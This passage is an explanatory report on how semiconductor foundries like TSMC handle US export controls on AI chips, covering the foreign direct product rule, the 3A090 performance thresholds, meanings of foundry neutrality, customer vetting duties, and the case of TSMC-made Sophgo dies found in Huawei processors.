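# Foundry Neutrality and the Policing of Chip Export Controls

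## How contract chipmaking works and how export law reaches it

A semiconductor foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Its customers, such as Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, are called fabless companies because they design chips but own no fabrication plant. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), opened in 1987, planning to make chips for anyone and sell none of its own. The arrangement requires a good deal of trust, because a designer gives the plans for its most valuable product to a factory that also works for its rivals.

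Since 2020, and especially since January 2025, US export rules have required foundries to find out who their customers are, judge what a chip can do, report to the US government and refuse some orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Whether a foundry can police its customers and still keep their trust depends partly on what it sees when it takes an order and what US law holds it responsible for.

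### From layout file to finished chip

Work on a chip starts long before the foundry sees the design. The designer picks a manufacturing process, or "node", with a name such as 5-nanometre or 3-nanometre (the names stopped matching any real length years ago). The foundry supplies a design kit for that node under a confidentiality agreement. The designer's engineers then describe the chip's logic in code, simulate it, and use specialised software to turn it into a layout of shapes. The designer need not give the foundry the code, the simulations or the documents that explain what each part is for.

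The foundry receives a layout file, usually in a format called GDS, that describes the geometry of every layer of the chip in billions of polygons. A factory can build the chip from this file, but the file need not label the block that multiplies matrices or state how fast the chip will run. BIS assumes that foundries hold this file. In a technical note, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) allows a foundry to estimate a chip's transistor count by running standard verification tools on it. The foundry already knows the chip's node and area.

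The foundry then makes the masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. An advanced chip needs dozens of them, and a set costs millions of dollars. Before making them, the foundry uses software to adjust the shapes in the design so that they print properly despite the way light blurs at such small scales. This means the foundry processes the whole design, but it does not need to know what the circuits compute.

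The foundry then prints the pattern onto wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres across, in a sequence of steps that takes around three months. Each wafer carries many copies of the chip, called dies. At this stage the foundry also learns how many chips the customer wants, which the layout files don't show. The number is a clue to the customer's plans. A start-up that orders a few dozen wafers may be building a prototype, while one that orders thousands of wafers of very large dies has a buyer for them. The foundry or a contractor also runs electrical tests, specified by the designer, to sort good dies from bad. These tests show whether a die responds correctly, and only incidentally what it is for.

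After that, the wafers are cut into dies and packaged. Some foundries do this work themselves. Otherwise the wafers go to a packaging house, an outside company that assembles and tests the finished part (also called an OSAT, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). Most AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the processor in the same package. A foundry that ships bare wafers may never know whether memory was placed beside its die or how many of its dies share a package, and both strongly affect the finished product's performance.

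Finally, the parts go to an address the designer supplies, often a warehouse or a company that assembles servers. The foundry never has to see the data sheet, the driver software, the price or the name of the end customer.

Foundries can still know a lot about the chips they make. TSMC's engineers work for years with those of a customer like Nvidia, whose public product specifications include details as fine as clock speed. Foundries know less when the customer is a small, unfamiliar designer or a design-services firm ordering for someone else, and those are the cases that worry BIS.

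### Who can make advanced chips

TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, by the usual estimate. This estimate comes from counts made earlier in the decade, so it is better treated as a rough guide than as a measurement for 2026. Across chips of every generation, TSMC took roughly 70 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, while second-placed Samsung took less than 10 per cent.

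Chip designers have few alternatives to TSMC at the leading edge. Samsung runs a foundry business in South Korea alongside its memory and phone businesses. Intel, which long manufactured only its own processors, now seeks outside customers. Rapidus, a Japanese company with government backing, has been preparing for volume production in 2027. China's SMIC, which is under US sanctions, lacks the most advanced lithography machines and makes chips some generations behind TSMC's.

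BIS's rules for foundries cover more than leading-edge chips. They apply to logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon surface. TSMC was already shipping such chips in 2015, and second-tier foundries such as GlobalFoundries and UMC can make them too. The rules also cover packaging houses, which is why the most recent changes, in the BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026, have caused concern in South Korea. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, described consequences for both Samsung's foundry and the country's packaging houses.

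Each refusal by a foundry matters more because contract chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies. A designer that TSMC turns away can try Samsung or Intel, but it must redo much of the physical design for the new process, and both companies are subject to the same US rules.

### Why US law binds a factory in Taiwan

BIS claims authority over a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Tainan for a Singaporean customer, even if the chip never enters the United States, because of the machines used to make it.

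US export controls reach foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), defines a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or a piece of software. A foreign-made chip can fall under the rule if it is the direct product of listed technology or software that US rules already cover, or if the plant that made it, or any "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software.

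The second route catches nearly every chipmaker. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and one machine is enough for the rule to apply. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covers equipment "whether made in the United States or a foreign country", as long as it derives from the listed US technology. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply etching, deposition and inspection machines to almost every advanced plant in the world, so a foundry would have to do without those machines to escape the rule.

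Besides the origin of the tools, each version of the rule has a second condition about what the chip is, where it is going or who is involved. A chip that meets both conditions is "subject to" the US regulations, but most chips can still be shipped without permission.

A licence requirement means that nobody may ship the item until BIS has approved the transaction. It is less absolute than a ban because BIS also sets a policy for reviewing applications, which can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. BIS can change this policy without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review under certain conditions.

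Other governments need not accept the legal theory behind these rules, and China's government denounces it as "long-arm jurisdiction". Foundries have a practical reason to comply regardless, because their plants need American spare parts and service engineers every week and BIS can cut off a company that defies it.

### Controls on companies and controls on chips

BIS can aim a control at a company or at a kind of chip. The two ask very different things of a foundry.

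The Entity List is the main tool of the first sort. It names companies and other organisations abroad that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. For certain listed companies, marked by a footnote, BIS applies a much broader version of the foreign direct product rule that covers items of any kind. A foundry needs a licence for a chip of any power if the chip was made with equipment derived from listed US technology and the foundry has "knowledge" that a company marked with footnote 1 is a party to the deal. That company may be the purchaser, an intermediate consignee or the end user. BIS also counts wafers, "whether finished or unfinished", so a foundry can't avoid the rule by delivering unfinished ones.

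According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS first created this mechanism for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that TSMC stopped supplying in 2020, and in 2022 applied it to Chinese organisations allegedly involved in advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction.

A control on a named company is easy to understand and, in the simplest case, easy to apply, since the foundry checks a name against a list. But a listed company can avoid the control by setting up another company under a different name. BIS tried to address this in September 2025. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains that the new rule would treat any firm owned 50 per cent or more by listed companies as if it were on the list itself. BIS suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the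 Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a chip designer half-owned by a listed company does not automatically face the same restrictions.

A control on a kind of chip is based first on the chip's technical properties and then on its destination, and depends less on names. For the most powerful AI chips, the destinations changed in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), shipments to three US country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, now need a licence. D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo and includes China. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips sent there would be diverted, but exempted shipments to companies with US headquarters if the shipper files reports. At the same time,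 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew a worldwide licence requirement that dated from January 2025 and that BIS had never enforced.

A licence is also necessary, wherever the chips are going, when the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. So even when a control applies to chips, the foundry must establish who its customer is, and it must now answer a technical question as well.

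### What counts as a controlled AI chip

That technical question has an exact form. The US control list has an entry numbered 3A090, and its first paragraph, 3A090.a, covers chips with at least one digital processing unit that meet either of these conditions:

- a total processing performance of 4800 or more; or
- a total processing performance of 1600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

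Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing power. For each processing unit on the chip,

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

and the chip's TPP is the sum over all its units. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate takes two numbers, multiplies them and adds the result to a third; AI models consist very largely of this. The factor of 2 is there because data sheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the larger input to the multiplication. Including it stops a designer from gaining or losing by quoting speeds at a different precision: 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4800. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts. Speeds that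 depend on skipping zeros in the data do not.

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres, which includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors.

Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 4992, just over the first threshold. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. The newer H200 has a TPP of around 15,800 and a density of about 19.

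The second condition addresses attempts to avoid control by making smaller chips and buying more of them. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1600 is controlled if its die is no larger than about 270 square millimetres. To avoid control, a designer would have to spread the same computing power over a larger area of advanced silicon, which is expensive. Adding cheap, older silicon to the package won't help, because dies with planar transistors don't count towards the area.

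These thresholds have stayed the same while the rules around them have changed. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed a date in the notes to 3A090.a but not the thresholds, and BIS announced no change to them in its summary of the November 2026 rule. The same entry also covers less powerful chips (3A090.b) and HBM sold separately (3A090.c).

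One large exclusion exempts any chip with a TPP below 4800, whatever its density, that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A graphics chip for gamers can therefore be exempt while a chip with the same TPP and density, sold for servers, is controlled.

A foundry cannot easily tell from what it receives whether a chip meets this definition. It can measure the area of its own die exactly, but TPP depends on peak speed. BIS assumes that speed to be the highest figure the manufacturer advertises, and the designer decides what to advertise. If several dies share a package, the foundry may not know the total area either. Nor can it tell from the chip layout which market the designer intends the product for. BIS responded in its January 2025 rule on foundry due diligence by requiring foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip until one of a few accepted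 kinds of evidence shows otherwise.

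## What it means for a foundry to be neutral

People in the chip industry use "neutral" in several senses, and a foundry can give up one and keep the rest. A foundry that must presume the worst about a customer's chip hardly looks neutral in the everyday sense, but it may still be neutral in others. MoneyWeek's *How Taiwan's TSMC became the world's top chip company* describes TSMC as a "neutral supplier" to fierce competitors and as the Switzerland of its industry, doing business with everyone and doing it in secrecy. This description makes separate claims about rivalry, whom TSMC serves and what it keeps to itself. The comparison with Switzerland also suggests that TSMC stays out of quarrels between states.

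The word "neutrality" covers five practices. Commercial neutrality means not competing with customers and treating them equally. Political neutrality means serving customers regardless of their country or their government's disputes. Keeping customers' information secret and not asking what a chip is for belong to neither, although people often assume that a neutral foundry does both. TSMC has explicitly promised some of these practices and made no promise about others.

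### Not competing with customers

Before TSMC, a company that wanted someone else to make its chips usually had to ask a rival. Chip History's *Morris Chang is the father of the semiconductor foundry industry* describes foundry work at the time as a side business that chipmakers took on to fill idle capacity. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang gave Toshiba, Fujitsu and Hewlett-Packard as examples of such chipmakers when he interviewed TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, for the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang* (2007).

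Chang's alternative was a factory with no chips of its own. In the best-known version of his pitch, TSMC would be "everyone's foundry" and "compete with nobody". Faster Than Normal's *The Dinner That Built the Modern World* attributes those words to him without naming a speech or interview, so the exact wording is uncertain. The substance is better supported, because in 2007 Chang recalled telling investors in the 1980s that American, Japanese and Korean chipmakers would not be TSMC's competitors, since none of them was in the foundry business.

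The company still describes itself this way. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC attributes its customers' trust to a commitment it made in 1987 "to never compete with its customers", and adds that it has never designed, made or marketed a chip under its own name. This is the plainest of the five promises, and outsiders can easily check it because a TSMC-branded processor would be hard to hide.

The original choice had much more to do with Taiwan's weaknesses than with principle. In remarks quoted in Stratechery's *Chips and Geopolitics*, Chang explained that Taiwan had few strengths in sales and marketing and almost none in intellectual property, and that its one possible strength was making wafers. Those weaknesses probably helped designers believe the promise at first, because a company that was in no position to sell its own chips gave up little by agreeing not to.

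### Treating customers equally

A foundry that stays out of its customers' markets can still favour some of them over others. In its published values, TSMC uses the word "impartial" only for its dealings with suppliers. It tells customers that they come first and that it values their ability to compete as it values its own, but that is not a promise to treat them all alike.

In his 2007 conversation with Huang, Chang explained why TSMC decided for itself how much capacity each customer got. Some rival foundries had offered customers a stake in a new plant, so that those who put up 15 or 20 per cent of the money got the same share of its output. This gave everyone a known entitlement, but Chang disliked it because customers grow at different speeds. Nvidia's business had grown about fivefold in a single year, and a fixed share would have held it back. TSMC therefore kept its capacity flexible.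 By Chang's account it satisfied most of its customers and "pleased all of the big growing ones". Huang remembered him visiting Nvidia alone to ask how many wafers it would need, and writing the answer in a black book.

So TSMC has always had to judge which customers will succeed, and it has committed capacity based on those judgements. Its customers now differ enormously in size. According to the same annual report, TSMC had 534 customers in 2025, and two of them accounted for 19 and 17 per cent of its revenue. The other 532 averaged about 0.12 per cent each. A small designer can't expect the attention those two receive, but it can reasonably hope that TSMC won't hurt it as a favour to a larger rival. TSMC comes closest to promising that in its line about valuing customers' ability to compete.

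### Keeping customers' information secret

TSMC's promise of secrecy is firm, but it has a legal limit. A 2013 version of TSMC's *Code of Ethics and Business Conduct* committed the company to "unwavering respect" for its customers' trade secrets and proprietary information. TSMC's ethics policy requires employees to keep such information confidential and forbids them to use it in a way that damages a customer. It also requires that any use of the information comply with the law.

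TSMC takes elaborate precautions to protect confidential information. *Semiconductors are a weapon in the U.S.-China trade war* (Barrett, 2020) reports that employees, customers and suppliers all sign nondisclosure agreements, and that TSMC walls off the networks of its 16 Taiwanese sites from one another. Some plants use printer paper with metallic strips that set off a sensor if somebody tries to carry notes out. Apple audited these protections before it became a customer, while it was fighting its previous chipmaker, Samsung, in court over intellectual property. Richard Thurston, then TSMC's general counsel, recalled Apple finding that TSMC was "doing things even they weren't doing". Thurston is not a disinterested witness, so Apple's decision to make TSMC the only manufacturer of its iPhone processors is better evidence that the protections are strong.

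All of this protects designs from thieves and rivals, but TSMC has not promised in these policies to withhold a customer's information from a government with a lawful claim to it. A legally required report that hurt the customer would comply with one clause of the ethics policy and violate another. The policy doesn't specify which clause takes precedence, though in practice the legal requirement surely would.

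### Not asking what a chip is for

TSMC's practice has long been the opposite of neutral in this sense. The company enforces a rule called "No ECCN, No Shipment". An ECCN, or export control classification number, is the code for a product's entry on an export control list, such as 3A090. According to TSMC's 2025 annual report, customers must supply this number and state the product's end use so that the company can apply for export licences. TSMC described the same rule in its report for 2020 and noted that Taiwan's trade regulator had certified the company's export compliance system in September 2012. By 2017 TSMC was listing training in export controls alongside training in protecting classified information.

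It is much easier for a foundry to ask customers how its chips will be used than to check their answers. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC warned that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who ends up using its chips and for what. Taipei Times (2025) reported the warning months after AI chips made by TSMC were found to have reached Huawei through intermediaries. The warning was convenient for TSMC but also largely true, because a layout file reveals little about the finished product.

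TSMC has a poor view of what the chips it makes are for, but it never promised not to find out. A foundry that had made such a promise might know just as little, but it would break its word by investigating. TSMC would not, though rules that force it to look harder may still upset customers who are used to being left alone.

### Not caring which country a customer comes from

In its published philosophy, TSMC states that the semiconductor business has "no national boundaries". In context, TSMC means that it must compete worldwide and will not confine itself to Taiwan. The statement does not commit TSMC to serving customers from every country regardless of what their governments do.

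Most talk of political neutrality comes from outside observers. Culpan's November 2019 Bloomberg Opinion column, *Caught between US and China*, portrayed Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, as a man who just wanted to make chips and did not want to choose between American and Chinese customers. A later TechCentral commentary stated outright, "TSMC's strategy has been to stay neutral." The company's executives tend to make a more modest claim. "We don't know politics. That's between the governments," chief financial officer Wendell Huang told NPR in an October 2025 interview for *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan*.

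TSMC has not been entirely separate from politics. Taiwan's government put up 48 per cent of its initial $220 million, and its founder, Morris Chang, recalled in 2007 that the premier telephoned a reluctant private investor to ask whether he would support government policy. In its 2025 report, TSMC describes itself as a "proactive advocate for legislative and regulatory reform". *TSMC founder warns of chip price hikes* (Wang, 2023) reported that Chang agreed with the US goal of slowing China's chip industry, though he had retired by then and did not speak for the company. In October 2024 he told TSMC's staff that globalisation and free trade had died, according to Taiwan News.

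In its 2024 report, TSMC says it stopped shipping to Huawei to comply with laws and regulations, which fits what its executives say elsewhere. TSMC has been willing to sell to customers from any country as far as the law allows, so whoever writes the law determines how politically neutral it is.

### Hard cases

A foundry can refuse a sanctioned buyer and still keep that buyer's designs secret. TSMC's break with Huawei in 2020 comes close to this case. TSMC gave up a customer that had provided 13 per cent of its revenue, so its political neutrality failed for Huawei, but it kept its promise not to compete and did not expose Huawei's designs. A foundry in that position still holds the layout files of the refused customer's earlier chips, so its secrecy matters to that customer even after the orders stop. Other customers keep everything they relied on except the belief that no government could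 end their supply. Barrett quoted Liu's reassurance that Huawei was one big customer "but we have 499 customers". These still included Chinese companies such as Xiaomi and Lenovo, so TSMC had not refused Chinese customers as such.

Suppose a foundry serves every country on equal terms but reports each order to one government. Many designers would prefer the foundry that refused Huawei, since even the size of an order is a clue to their plans. How badly the reporting breaches secrecy depends on what the report contains and who reads it. Sending a regulator the customer's name and a quantity is a much smaller breach than sending a layout file to an agency that might share it with domestic chip companies. The foundry is also not politically neutral, even though it is open to every country, because the same reporting affects customers differently. If the reports go to Washington, a Californian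 designer's plans reach its own government, while a Shenzhen designer's plans reach a government that may want to stop it.

The third case is a foundry that applies a discriminatory law evenly, such as the US licence requirement for AI chips going to companies with headquarters in China. Suppose the foundry asks all its customers where their parent companies are based, checks the answers with equal care and makes no exceptions for large accounts. It treats its customers equally in applying the law. The outcome still depends on their nationality, but that partiality comes from the lawmaker rather than the foundry.

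The foundry can shift the blame like this only where the law decides the case. If the law tells it to refuse customers it has reason to suspect, its staff must judge whether a young company in Shenzhen is more suspicious than one in Austin. They may turn the Shenzhen company away to be safe, and the foundry is then responsible for some of the discrimination. It also matters which country wrote the law. TSMC runs plants in both the United States and China, so when it applies American rules to everyone, it is following the instructions of one side in the dispute, however fairly it applies them.

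### The argument that policing undermines neutrality

The worry about export policing is mostly about secrecy, and about the promise not to compete, which makes secrecy easier to believe in. It can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Designers hand over complete designs because the foundry has no use for them except making chips.
2. A foundry that polices its customers acquires a second master, the government, with an interest in the same information.
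3. Designers who foresee this will withhold information, misstate it or leave.
4. They have somewhere to go.

Therefore policing undermines neutral contract manufacturing.

Premise 1 is close to how the industry describes itself. Daniel Nenni, who founded the chip forum SemiWiki, told Barrett that TSMC could assure clients it would never steal their designs and compete, because it did no design work. In *Why TSMC is Known as the Trusted Foundry*, Nenni (2025) again put neutrality first among the reasons for trust, but he also listed manufacturing yields, punctual delivery and scale. History suggests that designers can do without neutrality when they need a factory. In the late 1950s Chang ran a production line at Texas Instruments that made transistors to IBM's design, even though Texas Instruments was itself a chipmaker. Apple used Samsung, a rival in phones, before it moved to TSMC. The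 premise is more plausible if it claims only that designers hand over their plans more readily to a foundry with no other use for them. "Complete" is also too strong, since the foundry needs only the layout.

Chang unwittingly illustrated premise 2. The head of a much larger company once told him that he judged his plant managers by measures such as yield, productivity and cycle time. Chang replied that he judged his own by how many complaints he received from customers. According to the Computer History Museum, he said that a manager with very unhappy customers was in big trouble, however much money the plant made. A company run this way answers only to its customers. An employee whose job is to catch controlled chips needs some other measure of success, because doing the job well will sometimes make a customer very unhappy.

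BIS needs to know how powerful a chip is, how many the customer ordered and who will receive them. A competitor would like to know all that and also how the circuits work. The government was already involved before the US due diligence rule of January 2025, since TSMC had been collecting end-use statements for licence applications for years. An undated opinion piece in Taiwan News asserts, without giving a source, that TSMC shares information with Taiwan's intelligence and security agencies. The cooperation it describes concerns breaches and incident response, not customers' designs.

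Premise 3 treats three reactions with different causes as one. No designer can withhold the layout file, because the foundry can't make the chip without it, though a wary designer could stop volunteering anything else. Lying is riskier. A company with nothing to hide from BIS usually has more to lose from a false statement than from a true one, and the companies with the best reasons to lie are the ones the controls are meant to stop. The chips that reached Huawei through intermediaries are evidence that the foundry's questions can fail, but they are poor evidence that honest designers will hold back. That claim depends on honest designers having fears of their own, for example that an official will pass their plans to a rival, or that the information they give will later support a new restriction. Such fears could change their behaviour even if no government ever misused a report.

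The fourth premise is the weakest. Matt Sheehan of the think tank MacroPolo told Barrett in 2020 that there was no good substitute for TSMC. Samsung and Intel are subject to the same US rules. Designers of older kinds of chip have more choice, and TSMC expects growing capacity in mature technologies, especially in China, to challenge foundries elsewhere. But the due diligence duties concern advanced chips, so the designers who can most easily switch foundries face the least policing.

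The argument can work without premise 4 if its conclusion is about trust rather than sales. Customers with no alternative may keep ordering from a foundry they have stopped trusting, and tell it as little as they can. Someone who counts secrecy as part of neutrality could even argue that premise 2 is enough, because a foundry that passes its customers' information to a government is less neutral whether or not they notice. Only the claim that policing drives customers away depends on their having an alternative, and that claim needs evidence about what customers have done.

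### The reply from impartial rules

A defender of the export rules can answer that no foundry ever offered the kind of neutrality that has supposedly been lost, and that TSMC offered impartial service within the law. TSMC publicly commits to competing "within the law", tells employees to use customers' information lawfully, and had a certified export compliance system eight years before it stopped supplying Huawei. Its large customers have lawyers who can read these terms. Nenni puts neutrality first among the reasons to trust TSMC and sees no contradiction in also listing its regulatory compliance and its cooperation with governments.

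The defender can then argue that clear rules protect neutrality. A foundry that faces political pressure and has no rules to point to will decide case by case, in private. In 2019 Culpan predicted that TSMC would eventually take sides this way, through "quiet and subtle decisions" about what work to accept. A rejected designer would never learn whether the reason was politics, a legal worry or a bigger customer who wanted the capacity. A published threshold removes much of the suspicion, because the designer can calculate its chip's total processing performance before it spends money on masks, and a rival with the same chip and destination gets the same answer.

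Rules also let the foundry refuse officials who want more information than the rules require, because it can tell them to change the rules first. If every foundry has the same duties, none can win business by asking fewer questions. Honest customers also benefit when the foundry catches dishonest ones, because BIS could otherwise cut off the American parts and service that everyone's chips depend on.

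This reply shows that complying with export law is not always a betrayal. But "impartial service within the law" is too generous a definition of neutrality. If a government ordered foundries to send it a copy of every layout file, a foundry that obeyed for all customers alike would count as neutral under this definition, though few designers would call it that. The defender therefore has to limit what the law may demand, and the natural place to look for that limit is the designers' original expectation that the foundry would use their plans only to make their chips.

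The word "clear" also matters. A duty to compare a number with a threshold can be clear if the foundry can obtain the number. But a duty to notice that a customer seems suspicious is unclear, so the foundry has to make the private, case-by-case decisions that rules were supposed to replace. It then has a reason to err toward refusing customers, because US export rules can punish it for trusting the wrong customer but not for turning away an honest one.

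## Vetting customers: what a foundry can know about a buyer

How much a foundry risks by trusting the wrong customer depends on what US law counts as knowledge, which includes some of what most people would call suspicion. The best test case so far is TSMC's work for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC made chips for Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, and what seem to be the same chips turned up in AI processors from Huawei, which TSMC had stopped supplying in 2020.

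### Knowledge and red flags

Under the US export regulations, a company has "knowledge" of a fact if it is certain or nearly certain of it. It also has knowledge if it has "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact is true, according to the definition reproduced by Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog. "Reason to know" and "reason to believe" are variants of the same term. Officials can infer awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts it had, or wilfully avoided learning them, which lawyers usually call wilful blindness. The high-probability wording has been in the export rules since 1996. It also appears in the American law against foreign bribery, where it helps prosecutors pursue companies that bribe through an agent and avoid asking what the agent does. BIS (2004) proposed amending the definition, but the old wording is still in force.

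Carelessness alone doesn't meet this test, which requires awareness of a high probability. BIS can still impose a civil penalty for shipping without a required licence, whatever the exporter believed. Knowledge matters most where the need for a licence depends on it. The broad rule on Huawei, for example, applies only if the foundry knows that Huawei is a party to the deal.

A red flag is an abnormal circumstance suggesting that goods may be going to a forbidden use, user or destination. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lists 29 of them and sets out what an exporter should do. An exporter that sees no red flag may rely on what the customer says and has "no affirmative duty" to check, unless a particular rule requires it. If it does see one, it has to inquire, and it may ship if the customer has a good explanation. Otherwise it should drop the transaction or give BIS all the relevant information,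 for instance in a licence application. An exporter that ships anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge all along.

BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use. A policy of avoiding damaging information usually makes the penalty worse. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so a foundry might be liable if one of its layout engineers recognised a sanctioned company's circuit and told nobody.

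In practice a foundry has to ask who owns the customer, where the customer and its parent are headquartered, whether the address is real, what the chip is for and who will use the finished product. It should also find out who will package the dies, where the parts will go afterwards and whether the package will contain high-bandwidth memory. The memory matters because one red flag concerns chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, made for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country.

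In January 2025, BIS turned many of these questions into its *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*. The form is compulsory for only one class of customer, but BIS describes its 21 yes-or-no questions as best practice. The foundry records whether the customer lacks a website, whether its phone number and address belong to different countries, and whether its managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed company. Other questions cover orders too large for the customer's size and payments from countries not involved in the deal, but no question on the form is about the chip's design. A "yes" does not oblige the foundry to refuse the customer, and the form has a column for explaining how the foundry resolved the problem.

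### From Sophgo's order to Huawei's processor

Sophgo was an operating business, although American politicians have sometimes called it an empty shell. heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* describes it as a specialist in AI chips for particular applications. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* calls it a little-known firm affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware. Its order for an AI chip matched its business, unlike BIS's example of a bakery ordering sophisticated lasers, and was therefore harder to question.

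Huawei's Ascend 910B processor had been appearing in servers since 2022, and many people assumed that the Chinese foundry SMIC made it. Then TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened at least one of Huawei's best accelerators and found a die made by TSMC. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) first reported the finding in October, relying on people who knew of the unpublished results. TechInsights declined to comment at the time. When it announced its work on a successor chip, TechInsights (2025) confirmed that it had analysed the 910B's package and die in 2024.

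The explanation could have been innocent, because Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips before the 2020 cutoff and in 2023 was still selling a laptop that contained one. Huawei told Bloomberg that it had produced nothing through TSMC since the US rule took effect, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip". TSMC repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. This could be true even if somebody else had ordered the chips on Huawei's behalf.

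Two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters, in a report carried by The Japan Times, that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched one in the 910B. Such a match is strong evidence, because two companies would not independently arrive at the same arrangement of billions of transistors. The comparison isn't public, but TSMC's conduct supports the claim. TSMC disclosed in its annual report that in October 2024 it had told the US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted entity. The annual report named neither company.

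TechInsights, not TSMC's own vetting, identified TSMC as the maker of a new Huawei chip. TSMC went to the US authorities after TechInsights alerted it, according to the Reuters account relayed in *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024). On 18 October, after the first press reports of a US inquiry, TSMC was still describing its export monitoring as "robust and comprehensive", Taipei Times reported.

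TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) reported that Sophgo denied on its website any connection with Huawei, and said it had given TSMC evidence that it was unrelated to the Huawei investigation. BIS nevertheless put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, BIS added 16 companies in that round for helping to develop advanced chips that further China's weapons programmes. That reason is much broader than a finding that Sophgo passed TSMC's dies to Huawei.

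### The number of chips and the possible penalty

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they most likely ended up with Huawei. Other reports, such as PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion*, put the figure at more than 2 million. Heim's estimate is of dies, and the number of finished processors is probably lower because some dies fail and Huawei's later 910C combines two of them.

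John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, put the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million in an August 2026 letter to BIS, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. That is about $170 for each of the 3 million dies, and around 0.3 per cent of TSMC's combined revenue for 2023 and 2024. If the estimate is roughly right, Sophgo was a larger customer than most of TSMC's several hundred, so a small order size cannot explain the failure.

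US rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, which would be the maximum on $500 million of wafers. BIS has not always asked for the maximum. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for supplying Huawei with hard drives worth over $1.1 billion, or about 27% of their value. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026) reported a settlement at 50% of the value, again for sales to Huawei. But Applied Materials paid the maximum in February 2026, after unlawfully shipping about $126 million of equipment to the Chinese foundry SMIC (Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, 2026). At these three ratios, the penalty on $500 million of wafers would be about $136 million, $250 million or $1 billion.

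As of early December 2026, neither the US government nor TSMC had announced a charge or a settlement in the investigation. According to Taiwan News, BIS usually begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations and a proposed penalty and gives the company 30 days to respond. In a December 2025 letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025), Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable". Eight months later he was still calling the $1 billion penalty "potential". On 16 November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement on chip smuggling that cited record penalties and 17 defendants but did not mention TSMC.

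### What TSMC could have noticed

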